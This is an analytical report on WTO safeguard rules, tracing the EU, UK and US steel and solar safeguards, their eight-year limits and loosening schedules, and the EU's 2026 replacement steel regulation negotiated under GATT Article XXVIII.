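The UK's steel safeguard also reached the eight-year ceiling and ended on the same day as the EU's. The UK had inherited it from its time in the EU, and kept it for 19 product categories in 2021 and later for 15, according to Eurometal's *UK extends safeguard, Ukraine suspension to 2026*. In 2024 the Trade Remedies Authority, which investigates such cases for the UK government, found that producers in all 15 categories would probably suffer serious injury without the safeguard. The trade secretary then extended it by two years, as S&P Global (2024) reported.

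The UK could have argued that its eight years began only when it left the EU and ran its own safeguard, but it accepted June 2026 as its limit. The WTO's table includes no UK safeguard, and in a footnote the WTO takes no position on when the UK imposed its steel measure. One of the two safeguards known to have reached the ceiling is therefore missing from the 213 and from any count of durations based on that table.

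The US safeguard on large household washing machines is a useful contrast to the EU's on steel. The WTO's table shows two new US safeguards in 2018, the first since 2002, and although it doesn't name the products, they were washing machines and solar panels. The one on washing machines appears to have lasted about five years, with a first term of about three years and one extension of about two. If so, the United States left unused roughly three years that the rules might have allowed. The comparison has limits, because a government will find it easier to end a safeguard when fewer people depend on it. Washing machines are a small industry with few producers, while the EU was protecting more than 500 steel production sites in 23 countries.

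### Do governments plan for eight years?

The EU set its first steel term at just under three years, and Canada and India each chose three years for theirs, though four were allowed. These few cases don't fit the idea that governments treat the eight-year ceiling as a target, because governments doing so would start with long first terms.

Governments have a reason to choose a three-year term, because a longer one brings a mid-term review and exposes them to retaliation. The commentary chapter *Article 7, Duration and Review of Safeguard Measures (2022)* describes the duration rules as a system of incentives for relatively short safeguards. Judging by these cases, the incentives affect the first term, and the three-year threshold matters more to governments than the four-year limit.

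The EU's decision in 2021 doesn't look like part of an eight-year plan either. The EU could have extended the safeguard to 2026 in one step, but extended it only to 2024. The Commission rejected a one-year extension as disproportionately short because the pandemic had slowed the industry's adjustment. It also promised to examine whether the safeguard could end a year early. Eurofer, however, was already calling the extension a "long-term safety-net".

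The promised review took place in 2023. According to the European Commission's *No early termination of EU steel safeguard, review concludes* (2023), the safeguard would stay in force until its planned end date of 30 June 2024. By then the steelmakers and 14 member states wanted it extended.

In 2024 the Commission extended the steel safeguard by two years because the eight-year ceiling allowed no more. It gave four main reasons for the extension: world overcapacity, the US tariff, trade barriers elsewhere and weak demand. It saw no sign that the main factors would disappear or improve substantially in the near future, and the OECD expected steelmakers around the world to add about 160 million tonnes of capacity between 2024 and 2026. These reasons would have supported a five-year extension equally well.

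The EU probably reached eight years without planning to, because the import surge came from a lasting condition of the world steel market, while safeguards under the Agreement were meant for temporary trouble. As long as that condition lasted, each new review was likely to find that protection was still needed. The Commission could have ended the safeguard after the early-exit review or the 2024 investigation, but it kept the measure both times. It never found that European steelmakers could do without protection. The safeguard ended because it reached the eight-year limit, and a new EU regime for steel imports replaced it the next day.

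## Gradual loosening and the mid-term review

WTO rules require countries to loosen a safeguard gradually before it ends, but they don't set a minimum amount. The EU's steel safeguard lasted almost eight years, and the duty on imports above the quota stayed at 25 percent throughout. The EU loosened the measure only by raising the quotas. The US safeguard on solar panels lasted eight years, and the government cut the tariff from 30 percent to 14 percent.

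### What Article 7.4 requires

Article 7.4 of the WTO Agreement on Safeguards requires governments to loosen, at regular intervals, any safeguard lasting more than a year, to help the industry adjust. It sets no minimum size for the steps. A government could cut a 30 percent tariff on bicycles by ten percentage points a year or by a tenth of a point, and either would count as loosening at regular intervals. The article also doesn't specify which part of a safeguard must loosen. A government could let in more imports by cutting the duty, enlarging the quota or exempting more products, and could do one of these while tightening another. An exporter could challenge a token step under the general rule that a safeguard may be only as strict as necessary, but would have to argue about the state of the industry rather than the size of the step.

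The article lists only two possible changes, withdrawal and faster loosening, after the mid-term review of a safeguard lasting more than three years. It doesn't expressly forbid a government to tighten the measure, but tightening would be hard to count as progressive liberalization. The government reviews its own measure, decides what is appropriate, and reports the result to the Council for Trade in Goods, the WTO body above the committee.

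The general duty to loosen a safeguard applies throughout the period of application, which presumably includes an extension. However, the specific wording on extensions says that an extended safeguard "shall not" become stricter but only that it "should" continue to loosen. A government could read this as permission to hold an extended tariff flat, but the general duty makes that reading doubtful.

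It is also unclear how the three-year threshold applies to a measure that a government extends. None of the three periods of the EU's steel safeguard lasted more than three years. If the threshold applies to each period separately, the EU never had to hold a mid-term review. If it applies to the whole measure, each extension moved the halfway point, and the 2024 extension moved it to July 2022, which was already two years past. The Commission held reviews anyway, but a government that didn't want one could probably have avoided it by keeping each period to three years or less.

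### Two schedules over eight years

The US solar safeguard began on 7 February 2018. It placed a tariff on finished panels and a tariff-rate quota on solar cells, the components from which manufacturers assemble panels. The panel tariff started at 30 percent and was due to fall to 25, 20 and then 15 percent over the next three years, according to *Solar Energy Industries Association v. United States* (2023), a Federal Circuit appeals court ruling on a later change to the schedule.

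In February 2022 President Biden extended the safeguard for another four years, and the loosening almost stopped. The original schedule had cut the tariff by 15 points over the first four years, but the extension cut it by only one more, to 14 percent in the final year, according to Patel's law-firm article *The Section 201 solar tariff just died*. If the rate stayed between 15 and 14 percent throughout the extension, panel makers got roughly two thirds as much tariff protection in the second four years as in the first, measured by adding up the yearly rates.

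The safeguard ended on 6 February 2026, according to the US International Trade Commission (USITC 2026). This removed 14 percentage points of tariff at once, nearly as much as the 16 points removed over eight years of loosening.

By early 2025 the EU's steel quotas were due to grow by 1 percent a year. The Commission then cut that to 0.1 percent for 2025–26, the safeguard's last year, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission further restricts steel imports* (2025).

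The loosening was small in tonnage. According to a Council of the EU document, the regime that replaced the safeguard cuts the quotas by 47 percent from their 2024 level. EUROMETAL's *EU announces new steel import quota volumes and implementation changes* gives the new total as 18,345,922 tonnes, so the 2024 quotas must have totalled about 34.6 million tonnes. A 1 percent increase on that is about 346,000 tonnes, and a 0.1 percent increase is about 35,000 tonnes, or roughly one four-thousandth of the steel the EU uses in a year.

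Even at the higher rate, the quota would have grown slowly. A quota that grows by 1 percent a year is only 7 percent larger after seven increases. To double in that time, it would have to grow by more than 10 percent a year.

Much of the growth also went to quotas that importers weren't filling. For products whose quotas did fill, the extra room was small, and imports beyond it still faced the full 25 percent duty. A limit on the computing power used to train AI models could also rise by a fixed percentage a year, but the effect would depend partly on whether the limit was holding anyone back.

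The table compares the two schedules.

| | US solar panels | EU steel |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 7 February 2018 | 19 July 2018 |
| Last day | 6 February 2026 | 30 June 2026 |
| Duty at the start | 30% | 25%, above the quota |
| Duty at the end | 14% | 25%, above the quota |
| Share of the original duty left | 47% | 100% |
| What loosened | The duty | The quota, by 0.1% in the last year |
| What came next | 15% tariff from 4 December 2026 | 50% duty above a quota 47% smaller than in 2024 |

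The EU's 2025 changes slowed quota growth and also tightened the quotas in other ways. The Commission had opened a review on 17 December 2024, citing five grounds, and asked for views on matters including "the level of liberalisation" (European Commission, 2025). It then lowered the cap on any one country's share of the common quota for hot-rolled steel from 15 to 13 percent, according to EUROMETAL's *EU lowers quota volumes, introduces new quota caps*. EUbusiness' *Brussels strengthens protection for EU's steel industry* (2025) adds that countries could no longer use the full volume of unused quotas.

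Under Article 7.4, whether the extended safeguard had become more restrictive must be judged against the end of its first term, 30 June 2021. An exporter of hot-rolled steel that had hit the 13 percent cap could argue that no such cap existed then, and the Commission could answer that the quotas had since grown. The Agreement gives no method for weighing a larger quota against narrower access to it.

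### Raising a tariff at the mid-term review

The solar safeguard had a four-year first term, and the USITC delivered its mid-term review at the halfway point, in February 2020. In June 2019 the US Trade Representative had exempted bifacial panels, which generate electricity on both sides. He tried to withdraw the exemption in October 2019 and again in April 2020, but litigation in the Court of International Trade, which hears US customs and trade cases, stopped him both times. In March 2020 the USITC advised that the exemption would probably have significant effects on prices and trade and would limit the safeguard's benefit to the industry.

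Domestic producers then sent three letters asking, among other things, for an end to the exemption for bifacial panels and a slower fall in the tariff. On 16 October 2020 President Trump ordered both, raising the fourth-year rate from 15 to 18 percent. He wrote in his proclamation that the industry had begun to adjust, since its capacity, output and market share had grown, but that the exemption had weakened the safeguard.

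Under Article 7.4, the higher rate looks easier to defend than the end of the exemption. A tariff that goes from 30 to 25 to 20 to 18 percent still falls every year, even though the last cut is two points instead of five. Bifacial panels went from no safeguard duty to 20 percent, the third-year rate, in a single step. The government argued that it had only restored the coverage it planned in 2018. That fairly describes the original plan, but importers had ordered panels for sixteen months on the understanding that no duty applied.

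The Solar Energy Industries Association and three energy companies sued. Their case depended on reading "modify" in the Trade Act, the US law on safeguards, to cover only changes that let in more imports. After a mid-term report, the act lets the president reduce or end a safeguard if the industry hasn't made an adequate effort to adjust, or if changed economic circumstances have made the safeguard less effective. He may reduce, end or modify it if a majority of the industry petitions him and he finds that the industry has adjusted.

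Judge Gary Katzmann of the trade court agreed on 16 November 2021 and struck down both changes. He thought Congress had meant the provision as a way out of protection for industries that no longer needed it. Law360's *CIT Strikes Down Expansion of Solar Safeguard Tariffs* (2021) reported that he rejected the importers' procedural objections, including the argument that three letters from six companies were not a proper petition.

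Two years later, on 13 November 2023, the Federal Circuit reversed him. In cases like this one, the court overturns a president only for a clear misreading of the law, a significant breach of procedure or an act outside his authority, so it didn't decide which reading of "modify" was better. It found the president's reading reasonable. An earlier draft of the law would have let the president "reduce, modify (but not increase) or terminate" a safeguard, and Congress deleted the words in brackets. President Clinton also appears to have used the same power in 2000 to tighten limits on wheat gluten.

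The deleted words are good evidence for the president's reading. The importers' best argument was that the government's reading lets a president tighten a safeguard when the industry is doing well but not when it is failing, which seems backwards. The court accepted the government's reply that Congress may have wanted to give the president more flexibility to protect an industry's progress. This reading has some logic, because it withholds extra help from firms that have wasted their protection. But it is hard to square with Article 7.4, which mentions a faster pace of loosening as a possible result of a review but not a slower one.

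The court also listed limits on the power. The president has to wait for the USITC's report and a petition from most of the industry, and find that the industry is adjusting. He can't raise the tariff above 30 percent, the highest rate in the original schedule. These limits are fairly loose. A 30 percent ceiling would in theory let a president double a 15 percent tariff in the fourth year, and the court held that an industry that "has begun to make" an adjustment qualifies.

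The first term had ended by the time of the ruling, so it directly affected only bifacial panels imported between October 2020 and February 2022. Both courts were interpreting the Trade Act, however, and a US president's action can be lawful under that act and still break a WTO rule.

A further tightening in 2024 shows how hard the WTO rule can be to apply. Biden's extension had exempted bifacial panels, but he ended the exemption on 26 June 2024, except for some shipments already under contract before 17 May, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Import Restrictions Reinstated on Bifacial Solar Panels*. The extended safeguard couldn't lawfully be stricter than the measure had been in February 2022. The trade court's order then barred the government from enforcing the duty on bifacial panels, so an importer would say the safeguard had become stricter. The government could say the duty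 had been lawful all along, because the appeals court had since upheld the 2020 proclamation.

Biden loosened another part of the measure the same year by raising the amount of solar cells that could enter duty-free from 5 to 12.5 gigawatts a year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariff-Free Solar Cell Imports Expanded*. Judging the whole safeguard would require weighing the extra cells against the lost exemption, and Article 7.4 gives no more guidance on that than it does on steel.

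### What exporters have argued at the WTO

The United States once took a stricter view of other countries' changes to safeguards. Argentina put a safeguard on footwear in 1997 and modified it in April and November 1998, while the European Communities were challenging it. The panel report, WTO's *Argentina* (1999), includes a US argument that Argentina's "purported modification" violated Article 7.4. The European Communities complained that Argentina hadn't notified the WTO of its changes.

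The panel ruled against the safeguard for other reasons, mainly faults in Argentina's investigation. According to the WTO's appeal report in the case, the European Communities had based their claims on Articles 2, 4, 5, 6 and 12. The panel therefore had no Article 7.4 claim to decide, and the case is weak authority on whether a government may tighten a safeguard midway, even though one government argued the point directly.

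Japan brought a claim under Article 7.4 against Ukraine's safeguard on cars. In April 2013, Ukraine imposed duties of 6.46 percent on cars with smaller engines and 12.95 percent on those with larger ones, without publishing any plan to reduce them. It adopted a plan only in February 2014 and published it on 28 March, about two weeks before the first cut. The duties fell by a third of their original level each year, to 4.31 and 8.63 percent in April 2014 and to 2.15 and 4.32 percent in April 2015. Ukraine's schedule was steeper than the American or European one, though its duties started much lower.

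Japan argued that Ukraine should have provided for the loosening when it imposed the measure. Ukraine replied that the duty to loosen was separate from the duty to notify a timetable, and that it had loosened on time. In the US Trade Representative's *Third Party Submission of the United States of America* (2014), the US government took no position on whether the late plan broke Article 7.4, but it pointed out that under Article 12.2 a notification "shall include" a timetable. It argued that without one, exporters can't have a meaningful exchange with the government imposing the measure when they are consulted.

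Ukraine's distinction seems right as a reading of the text. Importers paid the same duties in 2014 as they would have paid under a plan published in 2013. But a carmaker deciding in the summer of 2013 whether to keep its Ukrainian dealers could not have known that the duty would fall by a third the following spring. A schedule that a government announces two weeks ahead lowers the tariff but gives companies little time to plan for it.

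The panel reported on 26 June 2015. It accepted ten of Japan's claims and rejected six, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *WTO arbiters propose that Ukraine revokes special duties on passenger car imports*, and, unusually, suggested that Ukraine revoke the whole safeguard. Ukraine decided to do so on 20 July, the day WTO members adopted the report, according to Mondaq's *Safeguard Duties on Imports of Passenger Cars to Ukraine Will Be Revoked* (2015). After that decision, the dispute about the measure's timetable no longer mattered much in practice.

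### Does loosening help an industry adjust?

The argument for gradual loosening is that a tariff that falls every year exposes domestic firms to a little more competition each time, so they have to cut costs as they go. Firms behind a constant tariff can put this off until it ends. A falling tariff also makes the final drop smaller.

The solar record partly fits this account. US panel makers increased their capacity, output and market share while the tariff fell from 30 to 20 percent. But the remaining tariff, rather than the cuts, may have caused this growth. The producers asked for slower cuts, so they evidently didn't think the schedule helped them.

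The USITC had to evaluate the safeguard after it ended, and it submitted its report on 5 August 2026. According to the report, its questionnaire asked producers how they had separated the safeguard's effects from those of plant closures, changes in demand, exchange rates, the pandemic and anti-dumping duties. Firms would struggle to do this for the safeguard as a whole, and would find it even harder to isolate the effect of setting the tariff at 20 percent instead of 25. Producers also have an interest in the answer.

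Loosening clearly suited the domestic industry in one case, the cell quota. In late 2023 most of its representatives asked the president to let in more cells duty-free or drop the quota, because panel factories in the United States use cells as an input. But they wanted cheaper components rather than more competition for their own product.

A bigger difficulty is that a schedule puts pressure on firms only if they believe it will be kept. Panel makers asked for a slower schedule in 2020 and got it. The Commission cut the growth of the steel quotas almost to nothing fifteen months before the safeguard ended. New measures replaced both safeguards after they expired. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Polysilicon and Its Derivatives* (2026) describes the new 15 percent tariff, which covers solar cells and panels, as a replacement for the "similar but narrower" safeguard. The old tariff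 had ended ten months earlier at 14 percent. A manager who had spent heavily to prepare for free trade in 2026 would have found that it didn't come.

The benefit to importers is clearer. A published schedule let a solar developer work out in 2018 what tariff it would pay on panels delivered in 2020, which is useful whether or not domestic firms become more efficient. One drawback is that buyers who can wait a few weeks for the next cut will wait. Importers also need to trust the schedule, and those who bought bifacial panels found in October 2020 that they couldn't.

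On this evidence, gradual loosening does more to prepare buyers than to reform the protected industry. But two long safeguards are a small sample, and nobody can observe how either industry would have behaved under a flat tariff. The evidence would be stronger if a government had scheduled large tariff cuts and kept to the schedule. The United States came closest in the first three years of the solar tariff, before it changed the rate for the fourth.

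## The waiting period, and what governments do when time runs out

The EU's steel safeguard expired on 30 June 2026, and a stricter limit on steel imports took effect the next day. WTO rules impose a waiting period to stop governments from restarting a safeguard as soon as it ends. But it applies only to safeguards, and the EU presented its new measure as a renegotiation of its tariff commitments, which has no time limit.

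### How long the wait lasts

Under Article 7.5 of the Agreement on Safeguards, a government that ends a safeguard must wait as long as the old one lasted, and at least two years, before applying another to the same product.

The EU's steel safeguard ran from 19 July 2018 to 30 June 2026, which is 2,904 days. A waiting period of the same length ends on 12 June 2034, so the EU could apply a new safeguard to the same steel products from the following day. The US safeguard on solar panels lasted exactly eight years, so the United States has to wait until 7 February 2034 to apply another.

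The EU's total includes 198 days of provisional protection. Article 6 adds provisional measures to the four-year and eight-year totals but doesn't mention the waiting period, so the EU could argue that only the definitive measure counts toward the wait. That would end the wait earlier, on 27 November 2033. The argument looks weak, because Article 7.3 treats the provisional period as part of the time a government applies a safeguard.

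Extending a safeguard delays the next one by twice the length of the extension. If the EU had let its steel safeguard end in June 2024, it could have started another in June 2030. Extending it by two years pushed that date back four years. A government that expects new trouble in an industry therefore has a reason to end a safeguard early, if it has no other way to protect the industry.

The Agreement doesn't define "a product" for this purpose. The Commission treated all its categories of steel as one product, so the wait presumably covers all of them. It wouldn't cover goods made from steel, such as office furniture, unless they had been under the safeguard too. A government could keep opening cases on related products, though each would need its own finding of injury.

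### Shorter waits

Article 7.6 exempts safeguards of 180 days or less from the ordinary two-year wait. A government may repeat one a year after the earlier one began, as long as the product has had no more than two such measures in the previous five years. A country could put a 180-day tariff on bicycles in January 2027, January 2028 and January 2029, but not again in January 2030. The tariffs would cover 540 days in five years, or about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for 180-day measures under the two-year wait.

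The exception is probably less useful than it looks, because each measure needs a full investigation. The EU's original steel investigation took 311 days, far longer than a short measure would last.

A government could also pass the 180-day threshold by accident and face a longer wait. Canada's provisional surtaxes on five steel products lasted 186 days, until an independent tribunal's findings led the government to drop them. If the waiting period applies even after a failed provisional safeguard, as the wording suggests, Canada could not have applied another to those products until 29 April 2021. Had the surtaxes ended six days earlier, it could have done so from 25 October 2019.

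Under Article 9.2, developing countries wait half as long as their safeguard lasted, but at least two years. India's duty on flat steel is due to end on 20 April 2028 after three years. Half of that is eighteen months, so the two-year minimum applies, and India could impose the duty again on 21 April 2030, a year earlier than a developed country could. If India extended the duty to the ten-year maximum, it would have to wait about five years, until 2040.

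### What Article 11 bans and what it leaves alone

Article 11 bans any emergency action on imports under GATT Article XIX that doesn't follow the Agreement. It also bans "voluntary" export limits, which would let governments avoid the time limits by private deal. A footnote allows the exporting country to administer a safeguard quota if both governments agree and the importing country has already imposed a safeguard that follows the Agreement.

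Under Article 11.1(c), the Agreement doesn't apply to measures that a government takes under other provisions of the GATT or under other WTO agreements on goods. Anti-dumping duties therefore fall outside it, as do tariffs that a government defends on national-security grounds.

The waiting period also does not cover GATT Article XXVIII, which lets a member change or withdraw a tariff promise permanently, whereas a safeguard only suspends the promise. Suppose a country that has promised to charge no more than 5 percent on bicycles wants to charge 30 percent. It must negotiate with the main exporting countries and offer them something of similar value, perhaps a lower tariff on motorcycles. If the talks fail, it may raise the tariff anyway, and the exporters may then withdraw equivalent promises of their own.

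A government that uses Article XXVIII doesn't have to show that imports injured anyone, and it can keep the higher tariff indefinitely, with no duty to loosen it and no waiting period. But it has to bargain for the tariff, and it doesn't get the three years during which exporters can't retaliate against a properly imposed safeguard. The safeguard rules let governments act quickly and without compensating exporters, but only for a limited time.

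### The EU's new steel regime

The Commission announced in its steel action plan of March 2025 that it would replace the safeguard, and it proposed a law on 7 October 2025. According to the law firm CMS's *Unprecedented EU Steel Regulation targets global overcapacity* (2026), the EU was looking for a new way to protect its steelmakers because WTO time limits prevented it from keeping the old one. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a text in April 2026. The Official Journal published it on 24 June as European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1384 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). (The Commission's web page European Commission's *Protecting EU steelmaking* (2026) misprints the number as 2026/1284.)

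| | Steel safeguard, 2018–2026 | Steel regulation, from 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| WTO basis | Article XIX and the Agreement on Safeguards | Article XXVIII, according to the EU |
| Duty above the quota | 25% | 50% |
| Duty-free quota | About 34.6 million tonnes a year in 2024 | 18.3 million tonnes a year |
| Room for tightening | No stricter than at the end of the first term | Quota may fall to 14.4 million tonnes |
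| Last day | 30 June 2026 | None |
| What it takes to continue | A new finding that the industry needs help and is adjusting | Nothing, unless lawmakers change the law |
| Exempt suppliers | Small developing-country suppliers; Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway | Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway |

EU lawmakers set the quota by applying imports' 2013 share of the EU market, about 13 percent, to steel consumption in 2024. They chose 2013 because world overcapacity had not begun to affect the EU market by then. By 2023 imports' share was about 20 percent. Under a safeguard, the EU would have needed a special justification to cut imports this far below recent levels, and the rule against tightening an extended safeguard would probably have prohibited the cut altogether.

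The Commission may raise or lower the quota by about a fifth without a new law, within a range of 14.4 to 22.2 million tonnes. Even at the top of the range, the quota would be 36 percent smaller than in 2024.

The lawmakers doubled the duty to bring it closer to tariffs in other large markets. It is added to any other duty on the same steel. Since 1 October 2026 importers have also had to prove in which country the steel was first melted. From October 2027 the Commission will consider this information when it divides the quota among countries.

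The regulation has no expiry date. According to its preamble, a long-term approach is needed because overcapacity is a structural problem unlikely to be solved in the short or medium term. World overcapacity was 602 million tonnes in 2024, and the lawmakers expected it to reach 721 million by 2027. The Commission had given similar reasons for extending the safeguard in 2024, when the Agreement still required it to call the protection temporary.

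Only the Commission's power to change the quotas has a term. It lasts five years from 25 June 2026 and then renews itself for another five, unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. The Commission also has to carry out several reviews:

- whether to add certain steel products, by 31 December 2026, and goods that contain a lot of steel, by 30 June 2027;
- whether quotas should depend on where the steel was melted, by 30 June 2028;
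- how the regulation is working, in a public report by 30 June 2028 and every two years after that;
- whether the regulation is effective, and whether the conditions that justified it persist, by 30 June 2029 and every three years after that.

None of these reviews can end the measure. The Commission may propose changes to the law after the 2029 evaluation. If it does nothing, the quotas and the 50 percent duty stay in place, whereas the safeguard tariff would have lapsed.

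### What the EU's partners got

The EU began Article XXVIII talks after proposing the law in October 2025. The Commission has held them with more than twenty partners, most of which have free trade agreements with the EU, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers on Implementing the EU’s Steel Regulation* (2026). By the end of June 2026 it had agreements in principle with 13 countries, which account for about 70 percent of the EU's steel trade. They include Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Korea, Switzerland, Türkiye, the UK and Ukraine. EU officials said all 13 had accepted the compensation and ruled out retaliation, the Ukrainian site Finance.ua reported in *ЄС скорочує безмитні квоти на сталь для близьких торговельних партнерів на 33%*.

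The compensation consisted largely of steel quotas. The Commission reserved half of the 18.3 million tonnes for countries with free trade agreements and opened the other half to all countries, including those with agreements. An EU official estimated that the partners with agreements could sell 33 percent less steel duty-free than before, compared with an average cut of 47 percent across all suppliers. This implies an average cut of more than 47 percent for the remaining suppliers.

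The total was fixed, so any tonnage the Commission gave one partner left less for the others. These deals don't increase import competition for EU steelmakers. Much of the compensation came out of the shares of countries without free trade agreements.

Some countries that reached a deal also faced large quota cuts. Türkiye's quota for hot-rolled sheet, the largest category, fell by 60 percent, from 1.59 million tonnes to about 640,000, according to EUROMETAL's *EU unveils tighter steel import quotas, new allocation structure*.

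The Commission gave a country its own quota for a product if it had supplied at least 5 percent of EU imports of that product in 2022 to 2024. Countries that had sold less share the remainder. In the Commission's regulation on country shares (European Commission, *Rozporządzenie wykonawcze Komisji (UE) 2026/1457*, 2026, Polish edition), the quota for hot-rolled sheet adds up to about 5.2 million tonnes a year. Only 22,256 tonnes of it are open to all countries without a named share, and a further 17,087 to those among them that have free trade agreements. In 2022 and 2023, Vietnam and Egypt went from selling almost no hot-rolled steel to the EU to selling large amounts within about a year. A newcomer could hardly do that now without paying the 50 percent duty.

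India's terms show how provisional the deals are. India exports about 4 million tonnes of steel a year to the EU. The draft EU–India trade agreement would guarantee it quotas of 1.64 million tonnes a year across all products, according to ETV Bharat's *India Gets 6.94 Lakh Tonnes Of Steel Quota Annually For Exports* (2026). Business Today's *India secures 1.9 MT steel quota under EU tariff regime* (2026) puts the figure at 1.9 million tonnes and reports that Indian exporters have been using the quotas since July, although neither side has ratified the agreement.

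For hot-rolled sheet, the draft agreement gives India 509,605 tonnes and the Commission's regulation gives 597,274. The figures may differ because the draft guarantees less than the Commission currently allows. If so, the Commission could later reduce India's share without breaking the agreement. The first review of the Indian quotas would start a year after the agreement takes effect, and later reviews would follow every five years.

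The other countries' shares are also unsettled. The Commission used an urgent procedure to divide the quota in time for 1 July, so its regulation on country shares can last only six months. In a press release, *New rules to protect EU steel industry from damaging impacts* (2026), the Commission promised to put the allocation to the member states again before the end of 2026 and to keep negotiating with partners in the meantime.

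### The first five months

After the first quarter, the European Commission asked producers, steel users, exporters and foreign governments for detailed information on the quotas' immediate impact. The consultation ran from 28 September to 11 October 2026 and was meant to begin regular monitoring, according to the Commission's *Monitoring the functioning of the new EU Steel Regulation*. The metals news service SMM (2026) noted that the consultation would not in itself change any quota or duty.

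By 19 November, about halfway through the second quarter, exporters had used up several of the new quotas, including some of China's and some of those shared by countries without their own allocation, and had used more than 90 percent of others (Haas 2026, *EU steel import quotas under FTA-CSQ and FTA-Others exhausted for several products*, citing Commission data). Under the safeguard, importers had left about a third of the total quota unused in some periods. The new limits are restricting trade in products where the old ones may have had no effect.

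Japan and South Korea then asked the EU for larger flat steel quotas. European steelmakers plan to oppose the requests, according to *Asian, North African exporters seek EU TRQ adjustments* (Silva, 2026), which relied on market participants at a trade conference in Düsseldorf. South Korea was one of the 13 countries that EU officials had described as satisfied in June. Its request doesn't prove the officials wrong, since a government can accept a deal and still want more, but their account shouldn't be taken as the partners' own view.

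No government appears to have brought a WTO case against the steel regulation by the end of November. Around the start of October, the WTO set up a panel in a case Russia brought against the EU over its carbon border levy and emissions trading system, not the steel regulation, according to EUROMETAL's *WTO establishes CBAM dispute panel at Russia’s request* (2026).

### The UK's version

The UK's steel safeguard ended on the same day as the EU's, and the UK also replaced it on 1 July. The UK cut its duty-free quotas by 60 percent and put a 50 percent tariff on imports above them. The new measure covers steel products that can be made in the UK, according to Business Standard's *India raises concerns over UK's steel measures in WTO, says official* (2026).

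Japan and South Korea raised the UK's plan at the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods on 20 and 21 May, before it took effect. India, Brazil, Türkiye, Switzerland and Australia also expressed concern. The UK replied that it was protecting its industry against global overcapacity and threats to its security. It argued that without the measure it was on course to become the first G7 country unable to make steel from iron ore.

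The Council returned to the subject on 16 and 17 November. By then the UK had proposed to raise its maximum tariffs to as much as 50 percent on 388 tariff lines, the individual product entries in a customs schedule. South Korea and Indonesia challenged the proposal, according to Financial Express. India, China, Australia, Switzerland, Türkiye, Singapore and Brazil were among those who asked for more information on the proposal's legal basis and method. They also asked what compensation was on offer, more than four months after the new tariff had taken effect.

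The UK answered that WTO members have a right to change their tariff promises. It added that the proposal would give it room to raise tariffs on other products if necessary. The proposal therefore goes further than replacing a safeguard, because it would entitle the UK to charge higher tariffs on products it has no present plan to protect.

The law firm Blomstein, in its Chambers briefing, attributes the UK measure largely to fear that the EU's measure would divert steel to Britain. The EU had cited other countries' tariffs. When South Korea complained in November about Canada's steel quotas, Canada defended them as a response to American tariffs and to steel diverted from other markets. The governments were reacting to one another's restrictions as well as to the original steel surplus, so it is hard for any of them to remove protection first.

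The EU and the UK have since agreed, at a summit on 20 November, to reduce the harm their measures do to each other's supply chains and to review progress on steel every four months, according to SteelOrbis' *EU and UK agree to strengthen steel trade cooperation* (2026).

### A safeguard under another name?

The EU told the Committee on Safeguards in October that its new measure was not a safeguard, but a WTO panel would not have to accept that label. Blomstein argues that a panel could look at the real effect of the EU and UK measures and treat them as continuations of the old safeguards. The waiting period would then apply, and the EU would have to withdraw its regulation until mid-2034.

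There is a fair amount of evidence that the regulation continues the safeguard. Its preamble describes it as replacing the safeguard. The Commission's regulation on country shares describes the product categories as identical to the old ones, although another Commission page reports that Parliament had two added. The Commission's factsheet, reprinted as EUROMETAL's *EU Steel Measure* (2026), acknowledges that the 5 percent threshold for a country's own quota comes from the safeguard. A page on the Commission's trade site is headed "New EU safeguards on steel imports from third countries". The heading may be careless and doesn't settle the legal question, but it suggests how officials think of the measure.

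On the other side, Article 11.1(c) excludes measures that a government takes under other GATT provisions, and the EU did negotiate under Article XXVIII. The new regime also differs from a safeguard in substance, because the EU changed its promises instead of suspending them and offered compensation. It reserved half of the quota for partners with free trade agreements, while a safeguard must apply to imports regardless of source.

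The EU's position looks stronger where it reached a deal. It had not finished its talks when the 50 percent duty took effect, and an exporter without a deal could argue that the EU was still only restricting imports to protect an industry, as a safeguard does. Blomstein also sees possible discrimination claims, because the EU may consider trade agreements and labour and environmental standards when it divides the quota. Blomstein thinks exporting countries can use the chance that a panel might treat the measures as continued safeguards to negotiate larger quotas, although the paralysis of the WTO's appeal body lessens the impact of any challenge.

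### Anti-dumping duties instead

A government whose safeguard is running out could also turn to anti-dumping duties, which have no eight-year ceiling or waiting period and don't require it to offer compensation. But it can impose them only on imports from countries whose firms are dumping, so buyers can switch to suppliers in other countries.

In the two long safeguards this report has followed, governments used anti-dumping duties alongside the safeguard rather than after it. The US solar industry was protected by both at once. In the EU, anti-dumping duties apply to several of the steel products under the new regulation. The Commission confirmed in its answers on the regulation that importers pay these duties from the first tonne, whether or not the quota is full, and owe the additional 50 percent once it is.

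EU lawmakers evidently didn't think anti-dumping duties could replace the safeguard. The preamble mentions the EU's existing duties on metals and argues that new steel capacity in other regions was cancelling out their effect. That fits with how duties aimed at single countries work poorly against a worldwide surplus.

Switching from safeguards to anti-dumping duties could be more attractive where one or two countries cause most of the trouble. Two cases can't show how often governments switch, and both concern industries with unusually strong political support. A researcher could use the World Bank's database of temporary trade barriers, which covers both anti-dumping duties and safeguards, to count how many expired safeguards were followed by an anti-dumping case on the same product.

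The steel regulation also allows the Commission to impose safeguards on steel under individual free trade agreements, and lawmakers waived the usual EU procedures so that the Commission could act quickly. Such a safeguard would have to respect any time limits in the agreement concerned.

### Did the eight-year limit fail?

If the limit was meant to end protection after eight years, it failed for European steel. The industry has been protected from imports continuously since July 2018, and the protection is now stricter than at any time in those eight years. Exporters might have done better without a limit. If the EU could have extended its safeguard again, the rule against tightening would have kept the duty at 25 percent and given exporters grounds to challenge a 47 percent cut in the quotas.

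This comparison may be unfair to the time limit, because the EU could have used Article XXVIII to double the duty in 2025 if it had been willing to negotiate. But the end of the safeguard set the deadline for acting, and once officials had to design a new measure, they had little reason to copy the old one.

The argument that the limit worked rests on what the EU had to do next. In 2021 and 2024 the Commission extended the safeguard after its own investigation and with member states' support. In 2026 it needed a law from Parliament and the Council, and talks with more than twenty governments. Partners with free trade agreements got a smaller cut than under an equal reduction, and India got its steel quotas before ratifying its trade agreement. The EU could no longer use a safeguard or claim that its protection was temporary.

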